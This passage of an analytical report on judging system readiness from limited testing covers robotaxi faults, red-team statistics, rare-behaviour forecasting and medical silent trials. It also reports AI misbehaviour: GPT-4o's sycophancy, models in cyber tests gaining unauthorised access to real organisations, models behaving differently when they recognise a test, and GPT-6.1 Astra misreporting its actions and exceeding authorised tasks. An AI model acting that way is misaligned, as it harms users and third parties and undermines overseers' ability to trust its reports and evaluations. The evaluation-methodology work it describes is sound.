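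Anyone could have foreseen the general danger that a pedestrian might end up under a car, which must then stay where it is. Pulling over is sensible after most collisions, but Cruise's software evidently did so without being able to recognise this exception. In a recall the following month, Cruise changed the software so that the car would stay still in such cases.

Road testing alone would probably not have exposed the fault. In the recall, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury would happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven roughly 5 million miles without a driver, which at those rates gives a 5% to 39% chance of at least one such collision. A clean record up to that October was therefore likely even with the fault present. To find the fault, Cruise would have had to imagine what could go wrong after a crash and stage it on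 a test track or in simulation.

The company later admitted in a federal case that its first report to NHTSA had left out the dragging. Regulators who rely on companies' crash reports may therefore be slow to learn of such a fault even after it has hurt someone.

### School buses in Austin and Atlanta

American drivers have to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around one. According to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, the Austin school district documented 19 violations and Atlanta schools documented six. In one Austin case, the car stopped briefly, then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

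This condition was foreseeable. School buses are common, the rule is in the driver's handbook, and Waymo says it tests whether its cars follow traffic rules. The cars generally detected the need to slow down or stop, but then moved off too early. Waymo has not explained publicly which tests covered this behaviour, so it is hard to say whether the tests missed the problem or the company judged the risk acceptable.

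Austin and Atlanta are the newest of the five areas in Waymo's crash comparison and account for only 11% of its miles. The fault may therefore have been related to local buses or streets. Alternatively, the cars may have done the same elsewhere, and these schools may have been better at recording it.

Waymo's crash figures could not have revealed that its cars were passing buses illegally, because the figures measure how often harm occurred and an illegal pass usually harms nobody. A company can reduce injuries by 82% and still have a fault that puts children at risk.

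The attempted repair also tested Waymo's judgement. Waymo told NHTSA that it had finished updating its cars on 17 November 2025, and it filed a formal recall in December. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) reports that NHTSA opened a review of the recall, covering 2,895 vehicles, on 6 November 2026 because most of the incidents it had identified took place after the update.

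The incidents after the update show that it did not eliminate the problem, but they do not prove that it had no effect. The period after the update was much longer than the period before, Waymo's fleet was growing, and schools and regulators had begun to look for violations. No one can tell whether the rate fell without knowing how many stopped buses the cars met. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has had no citations since March 2026.

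Remote staff, rather than the software, may have caused some of the later failures. Head Topics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix* reports that in January 2026 a Waymo car stopped behind a school bus and moved off after a remote employee wrongly confirmed that no children were present. The people who help a driverless car are part of its operating conditions, and testing the driving software alone would not cover their mistakes.

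### Floods, roadworks and a power cut

In late April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio drove into a flooded stretch of road. Head Topics reports that the system detected that the water might be too deep, but the car only slowed down and did not stop. Floods are a familiar hazard in that part of Texas. Waymo had presumably considered them, since its software could detect one, but the car still responded wrongly. Waymo removed roads with a high flood risk from its service area while it worked on a fix. This was a sensible precaution, but it depends on Waymo knowing which roads are likely to flood.

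A company can also meet new conditions in a city it knows well. Waymo's published crash comparison leaves out freeways, where it had driven few miles. After Waymo began using them, its cars entered closed construction zones at least 13 times in five weeks in two of its areas. The first case, in April 2026, involved a closed ramp in Phoenix, where Waymo had the longest experience. Years of good driving on the city's surface streets evidently had not prepared the system for a closed freeway ramp. Waymo restricted its freeway driving, but cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered roadworks in May, and a recall followed. California barred Waymo from the state's freeways in November, according to Albeu's Albanian news report *SHBA-ja heton Waymo-n pasi robotaksitë dyshohet se nuk ndalojnë pranë autobusëve shkollorë*.

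Some faults appear only when a company has many cars on the road. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars stalled at dark traffic lights. One stalled car would have been a nuisance, but dozens blocked streets and held up an emergency vehicle for 40 minutes. Workers had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. Waymo could have tested one car at a dark junction many times without seeing this problem, because the failures happened together and made one another worse.

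### Tesla and the customer fleet

Tesla trains its driving software on video from its customers' cars, which encounter a far wider range of roads and weather than any taxi fleet does. It began a small taxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

Tesla's large fleet provides broad training data, and it can also show how common floods, closed ramps or school buses are in a place before any driverless car arrives. Tesla is therefore well placed to estimate the share of trips in each condition, the w terms in the formula from the first section.

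It is less able to estimate r, the rate at which the car would fail in each condition without a driver. Nearly all of its fleet's miles are driven with a person at the wheel who can step in, so they measure how the car and driver perform together. Waymo's 2.7 million test miles in San Francisco had the same limitation, but trained specialists supervised the cars, and Waymo has since driven 82 million miles there without a driver. IIHS warns that ordinary drivers tire of supervising such systems and often trust them too much.

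Even wide driving experience has not settled whether a system can handle poor visibility. In October 2024, NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's supervised driving system after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. An investigation is not a finding of fault, but a national fleet regularly drives in these conditions.

Official data cannot show which strategy works better. The federal reports list crashes but not miles driven, and IIHS says that Waymo is the only company to publish its driverless mileage, so outsiders cannot calculate the other companies' crash rates. Even the raw counts are hard to compare. Jang found that Waymo leaves the operator field as "None" for a driverless car, while Cruise always entered a remote operator. Searching the 2021–2024 reports for "None" would return 455 incidents from Waymo and one from all other companies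 combined.

### Permits in stages

San Francisco had no say in deciding when Waymo and Cruise were ready for its streets, because California law leaves that decision to the state. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) proposes that regulators let companies expand in five stages, from testing with a safety driver to full commercial service without one. The early stages would limit the number of cars, their top speed, and the hours, area, roads and weather in which they could operate. To move up a stage, a company would have to drive a set distance while meeting standards for collisions, blocked emergency crews, unplanned stops, disengagements and stranded vehicles. The regulator could also send it back a stage.

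The San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA) distinguishes its proposed scheme from proving that a vehicle is safe. A limit on fleet size would not have helped Cruise find its fault, but fewer cars would have made a collision less likely while the fault remained. The proposed standards are placeholders, and SFCTA had to demonstrate the scheme with invented data because companies disclose so little. The measures also need work. Cars that stalled in a power cut would count against a company, but none of the measures named in the report's summary would record a car illegally passing a school bus.

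Holding back a safe system also does harm. Waymo cites a RAND study that found that deploying cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much better ones. By Waymo's own figures, its cars avoid about three injury crashes for every million miles they drive in place of people. That is a strong argument for letting Waymo expand on the kinds of road where it has this record, but a weak one for freeways, which the record doesn't cover, or for a new company that has driven few miles without a human driver.

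## Language models and agents between the laboratory and release

A company that releases a general-purpose language model cannot list what people will ask it to do, whereas Waymo can list the streets its cars will use before it opens in a new city. In spring 2025, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, "across every culture and context", according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

John Musa's telephone engineers could write an operational profile by counting how often callers used each operation. A chatbot company can count past conversations in the same way, but the mix of uses keeps changing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than the company had seen even a year earlier. The shares of different uses, the w terms in the formula from the first section, had shifted even though OpenAI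 had not decided to enter a new setting.

Releasing a more capable model can change how people use language models. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) points out that users may start to give a model new tasks once it is good enough to do them, and that people who want to misuse it may adapt their requests to its responses. A team cannot fully observe either change before release.

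The problem is even harder for agents, which are language models that carry out tasks through a series of actions, such as running programs or searching the web. Each action affects what the agent encounters next, so two runs that start from the same instruction can end up in quite different conditions.

### What a red-team test has to establish

Before a release, developers usually try to provoke a model into giving harmful answers, a practice they call red-teaming. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets out three requirements for inferring from such a test how the model will behave in use:

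- The test has enough cases to distinguish a real difference from chance.
- Its prompts represent the ones people will send in use.
- Good results extend to wordings and attacks that the test does not contain.

Kaur, of the company laboratory APIsec Research Labs, compared eight public test suites with the first requirement, using assumed rates of harmful answers. The suites contain between 250 and 2,100 prompts. Ruling out a harm rate of 1% at 95% confidence takes 299 prompts with no harmful answers, and seven of the eight suites are large enough for that. None has the roughly 3,000 prompts needed to rule out a rate of 0.1%. On AdvBench, which is widely cited and has 520 prompts, a model with a 0.1% harm rate would give no harmful answers 59% of the time.

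Kaur also calculates how much a clean result should change an observer's mind. Suppose the observer is undecided between a harm rate of p and a rate half as high. A clean result on n prompts multiplies the odds in favour of the lower rate by

[(1 − p/2) / (1 − p)]ⁿ

With 520 prompts, this factor is about 14 if p is 1%, but only 1.3 if p is 0.1%. A regulator who considers an unsafe release 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay would want a factor of 100. The table shows how many clean prompts would be needed to reach that factor.

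| Higher harm rate, p | Prompts for a factor of 10 | Prompts for a factor of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 460,514 | 921,028 |

These figures assume that the prompts are independent. Test writers often produce many prompts from one template, and the results are then correlated, like those of patients at the same hospital. If AdvBench's 520 prompts came in groups of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 between results in the same group, they would provide about as much information as 153 independent prompts.

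Developers seldom publish enough detail for outsiders to make this correction. Kaur reviewed nine public documents in which leading developers describe their safety tests. Only one result included exact counts of both harmful cases and trials, and none included a measure of how strongly the trials were correlated.

Exact counts can be ambiguous too. Anthropic reported that its Claude 2 model gave a harmful response to 4 of 328 prompts, which puts the rate per prompt between 0.33% and 3.09% at 95% confidence. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. If one harmful response was enough to count a prompt as harmful, between 4 and 20 responses could have been harmful, or 0.24% to 1.2% of the total.

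To examine the second requirement, Kaur compared AdvBench and another suite, HarmBench, with 9,089 real queries from a public collection of chatbot conversations. On one measure of shared wording, the test prompts had an average similarity of 0.18 to one another and 0.057 to the real queries. The suites therefore do not represent ordinary use. They may still represent deliberate attacks, as their designers intended, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

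For the third requirement, Kaur relies on published attacks rather than new experiments. A model that refuses a harmful request may comply when someone translates the request or presents it as part of a role-play. A team that tests only the original wording may learn that its model recognises certain sentences, but not whether the model avoids the harm those sentences describe.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

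Developers test a model with hundreds or thousands of prompts, while deployed models answer billions of queries a day. Jones and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic, developed a way to forecast behaviour too rare to appear in these tests.

An ordinary test takes one answer to each query and records whether it was harmful. But a model's answers vary, so each query has some probability of producing a harmful answer, which Jones and colleagues call its elicitation probability. Two queries can both produce harmless answers in a test even though one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful one and the other a 1 in 10 million chance. Measuring these probabilities shows the team this difference in risk, which the test results do not.

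The method then estimates how the highest probability grows with the number of queries:

1. Convert each query's elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p).
2. Take the ten queries with the highest scores.
3. Fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of queries that score higher.
4. Extend the line to estimate the scores of rarer queries.

Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has a 1 in 10,000 (10⁻⁴) chance of producing the behaviour, and the riskiest of 1,000 has a 1 in 1,000 (10⁻³) chance. The size of the exponent has fallen by a quarter, from 4 to 3. If it keeps falling by a quarter with each tenfold increase in queries, it will be 2.25 at 10,000 queries and about 1.69 at 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would then have about a 2% chance of producing the behaviour.

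The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, these values follow one of three types of distribution, and Jones and colleagues assume that elicitation scores follow one of these, the Gumbel.

Jones and colleagues tested the forecasting method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. They used 100, 500 or 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000.

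The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, a factor of about 50. If 72% of them were within one power of ten, the others must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten, a factor of about 3,000. The average difference between forecast and actual value was below 2 percentage points, so these were mostly errors in very small probabilities. The method underestimated the risk 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

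Jones and colleagues also forecast how often a model would choose harmful actions, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions. They varied the system prompt, the standing instructions that a business gives a model. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 when no system prompt in the sample had made the harmful choice the more likely one, which is when a developer most needs the forecast.

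A small risk per query can add up over many queries. If each of 500,000 queries has a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)^500,000, or about 99%. A behaviour that none of the developer's test prompts reliably produces can therefore be almost certain to appear in use.

The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test. Jones and colleagues think the method would extend to billions of queries, but going from 1,000 queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and they had no results to check such a forecast against.

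The method also assumes that test queries and real queries come from the same distribution, so it can help with Kaur's first requirement, enough cases, only if the test already meets the second, representative cases. Jones and colleagues suggest getting realistic queries from past conversations or a small trial release. That would work better for stable uses than for new uses or attackers who change their approach.

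### One model and two scores on the same day

A language model's score also depends on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. The harness determines what input the model receives, which tools it can use and what information it can keep from one step to the next.

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, shows how much a model's score can depend on the harness, the software that runs it during a test. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports its results on a set of turn-based puzzle games that come without instructions, so a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Astra's best score was 62.7% under ARC Prize's Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model writes. Its best score rose to 99.9% under the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long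 conversations.

The two best scores came from different levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model works through a problem before acting. The gap is also large when the level is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
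| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The harness also changed how much reasoning effort mattered. Under the Standard harness, the score ranged from 17.5% to 62.7% depending on effort, and the model did better with no reasoning than with a little. Under the Provider Adapter, effort made almost no difference. A team that had studied effort under only one harness would have badly misjudged its effect under the other.

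Reports of the result often left out this condition. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* explains that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, although only the lower score came from the Standard harness. TNW had made the same comparison in its own coverage. Under the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

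A customer will find the score from the harness closest to their own software more useful, but even that score covers a narrow kind of task. ARC Prize cautions that its games have fixed rules and definite goals and do not represent the open-endedness of the real world.

The choice of harness matters for safety tests too. A developer that tests for a dangerous ability with a weak harness may take a low score to mean that the model lacks the ability, even though a user with better software may be able to bring it out.

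### Agents that did the engineering but not the research

Many tests of agents use tasks that a computer can score, such as making a program run faster. Agents have beaten human experts on several such tasks in AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents could also handle a research question with no fixed measure of success.

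The agents, each running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, worked on the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect distribution shift in models that work with tables of data. Neither paper had been published, so the agents could not find the answers online or have learned them in training. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the papers then reviewed the agents' work.

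The agents searched the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote complete papers. People had to fix one bug in the agents' software, and later extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but the agents did all the research engineering. The original authors still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

The agents' main weakness was their judgement about the research. Both began with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after small, weak experiments. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent, although neither judged its paper good enough.

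Other AI systems reviewed the drafts and pointed out many of the faults that the human reviewers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims instead of changing the research. When one reviewing tool was more favourable than the others, both agents gave its review too much weight.

Before the experiments, Kirgis and colleagues asked twelve collaborators who work on AI research, evaluation and policy to predict the results. Not everyone answered every question.

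| Possible result | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A paper worth at least a "weak accept" | Median chance 30% | Neither paper was |
| Some finding of interest to the original authors | Median chance 60% | Yes, minor ones |
| Shortcuts a skilled researcher would avoid | 10 of 12 expected them | Yes |
| A loop of errors the agent could not resolve | 9 of 11 expected it | No |
| Obvious formatting faults | 7 of 11 expected them | Yes |

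The collaborators were mostly right about the agents' weaknesses in research but misjudged most of their engineering. Two papers are too few to show whether 30% was a good estimate. But the forecasts suggest that people who know the field well can be too optimistic about one part of a task and too pessimistic about another, so a single overall impression of an agent's ability is a poor guide.

The original authors knew that an AI had written the papers and may have favoured their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues accept this risk because anonymous review also has serious problems. When two NeurIPS committees judged the same papers, each rejected about half of those the other accepted. Kirgis and colleagues also repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, and saw nearly all the same failures. Newer models may do better, and the result may not apply to research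 with a clear numerical target. But it shows that a developer could test an agent's engineering ability thoroughly and still know little about whether it can conduct a research project.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that then powered ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw it on 28 April.

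OpenAI's offline evaluations of the update, which run a model on stored prompts, generally looked good. The small number of users who tried the model in an A/B test, which compares two versions of a product in live use, also seemed to like it. However, some of the expert testers who spent time talking to the model felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back the update because of these impressions alone, and it chose to release it.

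None of the tests that OpenAI used to approve releases measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The A/B test was also less independent of training than it seemed, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and its A/B tests use the same kind of rating to judge a model. Training and testing therefore both favoured answers that users approved of, and neither measured whether those answers were good for them.

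The combination of changes may also have caused the sycophancy. OpenAI had tested several improvements separately, and each had looked beneficial. Its early assessment was that together they weakened the main training signal that had limited it.

OpenAI later called the release the wrong decision and said it should have paid more attention to the expert testers. These testers had worked with earlier versions, so they had some of the practice and feedback that Kahneman and Klein say reliable intuition requires. But they had not identified sycophancy as the problem, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. One correct warning does not show that such warnings are usually correct. To know how much weight the testers' doubts deserve, OpenAI would need to compare how often they had doubts about updates that later caused trouble with how often they had doubts about updates that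 did not.

By Sunday 27 April, two days after the full release, OpenAI could see from users' feedback and its own monitoring that something was wrong. It promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over behavioural problems even when the numerical results looked good.

### When a team is wrong about its own test conditions

A team can also misunderstand the conditions in which it has tested its system. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which models had to break into fictional computer systems. Models were told they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, a company that ran some of the tests. In six test runs, models reached the internet and gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

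The earliest incidents happened in April 2026, but neither company discovered the mistake until late July. Anthropic started looking only after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 runs and identified all three incidents within two days. The evidence had been in its records for up to three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached had not noticed anything either.

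Anthropic's engineers showed in their quick review that they had the skill to find the problem, but they had not checked a basic fact about the test because they believed they already knew it. Anthropic acknowledges that checking the internet connections beforehand or monitoring the runs live could have revealed the mistake sooner.

Six runs in 141,006 would hardly change an average test score. The more serious problem is that a written description of test conditions may be wrong, even when experts with no reason to mislead wrote it. Anyone who uses past results to judge a new setting needs to check that the team was right about the old one.

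### Models that recognise a test

Unlike most systems in this report, a language model may behave differently when it is being tested, because its prompt can contain signs that the situation is artificial. If it behaves better when it detects a test, its good results may not carry over to real use.

The size of this effect depends on how well the test separates safe models from unsafe ones. Kaur gives an invented example in which skilled testers can provoke harmful behaviour from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the testers fail to provoke harmful behaviour from a model, the odds that it is acceptable rise by a factor of (1 − 0.1)/(1 − 0.9), or 9.

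Suppose that half of the unsafe models would recognise this kind of test and behave well throughout. The testers would then fail with 55% of unsafe models, and a failed attempt would raise the odds that a model is safe by a factor of only 0.9/0.55, or about 1.6. However many times the testers tried, half of the unsafe models would still pass, so a perfect record could at most double the odds.

Kaur recommends first trying the test on a model known to have the harmful ability, to measure how often the testers find it. This guards against testers who are not good enough. But if the new model is better than the first model at recognising tests, the testers will overestimate their chance of finding the ability in the new one.

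Concealing the test may not be a lasting solution. Kirgis and colleagues told their agents that they were being evaluated, partly because they think concealment is becoming infeasible with capable models. They acknowledge that the disclosure may have affected the agents' behaviour.

Anthropic's July 2026 review describes six runs in which a model reached real organisations. In five of them, the model eventually concluded that its target was real, but it stopped for that reason in only one. In the other four, all with Claude Opus 4.7, it carried on, and in two of these it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. In the sixth run, a different model considered that it might be on the real internet but decided that the environment was staged, partly because the system's calendar showed the year 2026.

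These six runs cannot show how often models recognise tests in general, because Anthropic selected them for having gone wrong and they involved three different models. They do show that a model can also mistake real use for a test, and it may then do things it would otherwise avoid. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in use. In either case, the team needs to know what the model's behaviour depends on, and it cannot learn this from a record of good behaviour in tests.

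### The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its own test results. The model was to succeed GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had introduced earlier in September as its most aligned model, saying users could delegate tasks to it "with greater confidence".

According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes did not accurately report what it had done, and it tended to go beyond the tasks users had authorised without asking for further instructions. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" in these respects.

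The decision is evidence that a team can judge its own system harshly even when it has a strong incentive to release it. OpenAI had planned to put the model into ChatGPT and its coding product, Codex, and the announcement came a day before its annual developer conference. But OpenAI also had a reason not to release it, because another failure by an agent that exceeded its authority would have been unusually damaging after the summer's security incidents.

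The 2026 tests also measured the problem directly and gave unfavourable results, so the decision required less trust in anyone's intuition. With GPT-4o in 2025, the tests had not measured the problem directly, and OpenAI had to weigh a few testers' impressions against favourable results.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether OpenAI was right. When a team cancels a release, it never sees how the model would have behaved with users, so it gets much less feedback than it would from a release it came to regret. It might never find out if its standards were too strict. The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* adds that the model did worse than the previous version in two safety evaluations, but the original report did not name them. Outsiders therefore could not check how large the difference was or how closely the tests resembled real use.

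OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, nearly two months later. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports the company's claims that the model was better at complex professional work and followed users' directions more closely when producing documents. Those claims alone do not show that OpenAI had fixed the faults that stopped the release of GPT-6.1, because a model can follow directions about a document and still exceed its authorised limits or report its actions dishonestly.

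## Judging readiness from limited data

A hospital or regulator often has to decide whether to use a system somewhere new when almost all the evidence comes from somewhere else. The following procedure gets as much as possible out of that evidence and shows where it is too thin:

1. State what the system should do in the new setting and the highest acceptable failure rate.
2. List the conditions it will meet there and the share of cases in each.
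3. Calculate an upper bound on the failure rate in each condition separately.
4. Run further tests where they would lower the combined bound most.
5. Widen use in steps, and decide beforehand what would stop it.

### A worked example

Suppose a team has built a model that looks for broken wrists in X-rays. At the team's home hospital, the model made no mistakes on the X-rays of 1,000 patients. Another hospital wants to use it at night, when no radiologist is on duty and the doctors misread about 3% of wrist X-rays. This hospital counts both missed fractures and false alarms as failures, and would accept a failure rate of 2%.

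The home hospital mostly X-rayed adults on a fixed machine. The new one X-rays more children and uses a portable machine more often. If there are no failures in n trials, the zero-failure formula gives an upper bound on the failure rate of 1 − 0.05^(1/n) at 95% confidence.

| Condition | Clean trials | Upper bound | Share at the new hospital | Contribution to the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults, fixed machine | 900 | 0.33% | 50% | 0.17 points |
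| Adults, portable machine | 80 | 3.7% | 30% | 1.10 points |
| Children | 20 | 13.9% | 20% | 2.78 points |

The combined bound is about 4.1%, twice what the hospital would accept. If the team had treated its 1,000 trials as a single group, it would have claimed a bound of 0.3%.

The 4.1% total also carries less than 95% confidence, because it relies on all three bounds being correct. Each bound has up to a 5% chance of being too low, so the chance that at least one is too low is at most 15%, which leaves at least 85% confidence in all three. To have 95% confidence in the total, the hospital can calculate each bound at 98.3% confidence, which raises the total to 5.4%.

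Adding the bounds is cautious, because a model at its limit in all three conditions would hardly ever pass all 1,000 trials. If no trials fail, a tighter bound of 2.8% holds at 95% confidence, which is the children's contribution alone. Any combination of failure rates with a higher total would have less than a 5% chance of producing no failures. But 2.8% is still too high, and the simple sum also works when some trials fail.

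The hospital could start by using the system only for adults and sending children's X-rays to a radiologist. The combined bound for adults is about 1.6%, or 1.9% if both bounds are to hold together with 95% confidence. Excluding a condition can therefore lower the bound as much as testing it.

### Where the next 200 trials should go

If the hospital wants to include children, the team needs more trials. The table shows the combined bound after 200 more, assuming none fails.

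| Where the 200 trials go | Combined bound |
|---|---|
| All to adults on the fixed machine | 4.0% |
| Same proportions as the old test | 3.4% |
| All to adults on the portable machine | 3.3% |
| Same proportions as the new hospital | 1.8% |
| All to children | 1.5% |
| 85 to adults on the portable machine, 115 to children | 1.1% |

A condition with share w and n clean trials contributes about 3w/n to the total, so one more trial lowers the total by about 3w/n². At the start, a child's X-ray lowers it several hundred times as much as another adult's from the fixed machine. That advantage shrinks as the children's trials accumulate, and some of the 200 then lower the total more in other conditions. The total is lowest when the numbers of trials in the two thinly tested conditions are proportional to the square roots of their shares, which gives the split in the last row.

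With that split, the total is 1.6% even if all three bounds must hold with 95% confidence, so the team could support its claim. One failure among the children would raise the total to 1.8%, and two would raise it to 2.1%, which is over the limit.

### Estimating what nobody has seen yet

The list of conditions may be incomplete. Some patients at the new hospital will have plaster casts, metal plates or old fractures, and none of these appears in the table. Alan Turing and I. J. Good devised a way to estimate how much is missing from such a list while they were breaking German codes in the Second World War. It uses a sample of cases sorted into kinds:

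share of future cases of an unseen kind ≈ number of kinds met exactly once / number of cases

Suppose the new hospital sorts 200 consecutive wrist X-rays by age group, machine and anything unusual in the picture. It finds 31 kinds, of which 12 occur only once. It can then estimate that about 12/200, or 6%, of future X-rays will be of a kind not seen among the 200. The hospital doesn't need to know which wrists were broken to make this estimate.

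This works because each X-ray in the sample can be treated as if it came from the next patient and compared with the other 199. It is new only if no other X-ray is of the same kind, which is true for 12 of the 200, or 6%.

The estimate is rough for small samples. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) puts the estimate's worst-case mean squared error at about 0.62/n, where n is the number of cases. The typical error is therefore at most 5.6 percentage points for 200 cases, nearly as large as the estimate itself, and at most 1.8 points for 2,000 cases.

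The cases must also be a random sample of real use. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which uses the same estimate for facts in training text, assumes independent draws from a single distribution. An estimate based on X-rays from the home hospital would only cover what remains unseen at that hospital. If a team assembles the test set by hand, the estimate can take any value, from 100% with one example of each kind to zero with two of each.

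The result also depends on how finely the hospital sorts its cases. If it distinguishes only adults from children, it will soon have seen both kinds, but it may still know nothing about cases with plaster casts. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026), which applies the method to deployed machine-learning systems, also counts as blind spots the kinds of case that a team has seen too few times. If the hospital wanted at least 50 trials of each kind, children, with only 20 trials, would be a blind spot covering 20% of its patients.

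If 6% of cases are of kinds that don't appear among the 200, they could raise the failure rate by as much as 6 percentage points. Some of the 200 may also be of kinds missing from the team's tests. These add to the untested share, and the hospital can count them directly. The hospital can limit the harm by having a radiologist read any unfamiliar case, provided that someone reliably recognises it as unfamiliar.

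### Silent trials

Even with a complete list, the calculation assumes that the model's failure rate for each kind of patient is the same at both hospitals, and the 1,000 trials at the original hospital cannot show whether that is true. The new hospital can find out with a silent trial, running the model on live cases but hiding its output from the staff who treat the patients.

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with swollen kidneys will need surgery. On a random fifth of the original data, its AUC was 0.90. When the team ran it silently on new patients between August and December 2020, its AUC was 0.50, no better than chance. At the chosen cut-off, it classified all 523 kidneys as obstructed.

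The researchers first suspected a difference in the patients, who were younger than before and whose obstructed kidneys were more often on the right side. Adding age and kidney side to the model raised the AUC only to 0.51. They then noticed that the original images were JPEGs, while the new ones were PNGs. Saving the new images as JPEGs before running the model raised the AUC to 0.85. After retraining the model with the new cases, they ran a second silent trial on 711 kidneys, and the AUC was 0.91.

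People who knew the disease and the model well had sensibly proposed age and side as explanations, but the main cause was a detail of data handling that would probably have been missing from any list of conditions. *DEPLOYR*, a paper on software for running models inside hospital records, notes that silent trials can also reveal that an earlier test excluded patients using information that was not yet available when the model had to make its prediction.

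Separate bounds are also useful in silent trials. Kwong and colleagues report that the final model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup they could assess, and they take this as support for its safety. Among girls it caught 100%, but that was only six kidneys. A model that misses 39% of obstructed kidneys in girls would still catch all six about 5% of the time.

In the worked example, the team could instead use the next 200 trials for a silent trial at the new hospital. If the model reads 200 consecutive X-rays there correctly, the upper bound on its overall failure rate at that hospital is 1.5% at 95% confidence. This is higher than the 1.1% in the table, but it doesn't rely on the home hospital's results or the estimated mix of patients, because consecutive cases arrive in the right proportions, rare kinds included.

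Only about 40 of the 200 cases would be children, and 40 cases without a failure are still consistent with a 7% failure rate. If the hospital wants a separate 2% bound for children, it needs 149 children's cases without a failure. At 100 wrist X-rays a week, collecting the 200 cases would take two weeks, and collecting the remaining children's cases would take about five or six more.

A silent trial also needs correct answers to compare with the system's outputs, and many seem to have lacked them. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 published from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported technical scores, but far fewer reported checking the system's outputs against what was wrong with the patients on site. There were no formal guidelines for such trials. Because doctors don't see the output during a silent trial, it can't show what they will do once they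 see it. *AI as an intervention* recommends using silent trials to measure outcomes close to the one that matters, before a more expensive randomised trial measures the effect on patients.

### Replacing external validation with local tests

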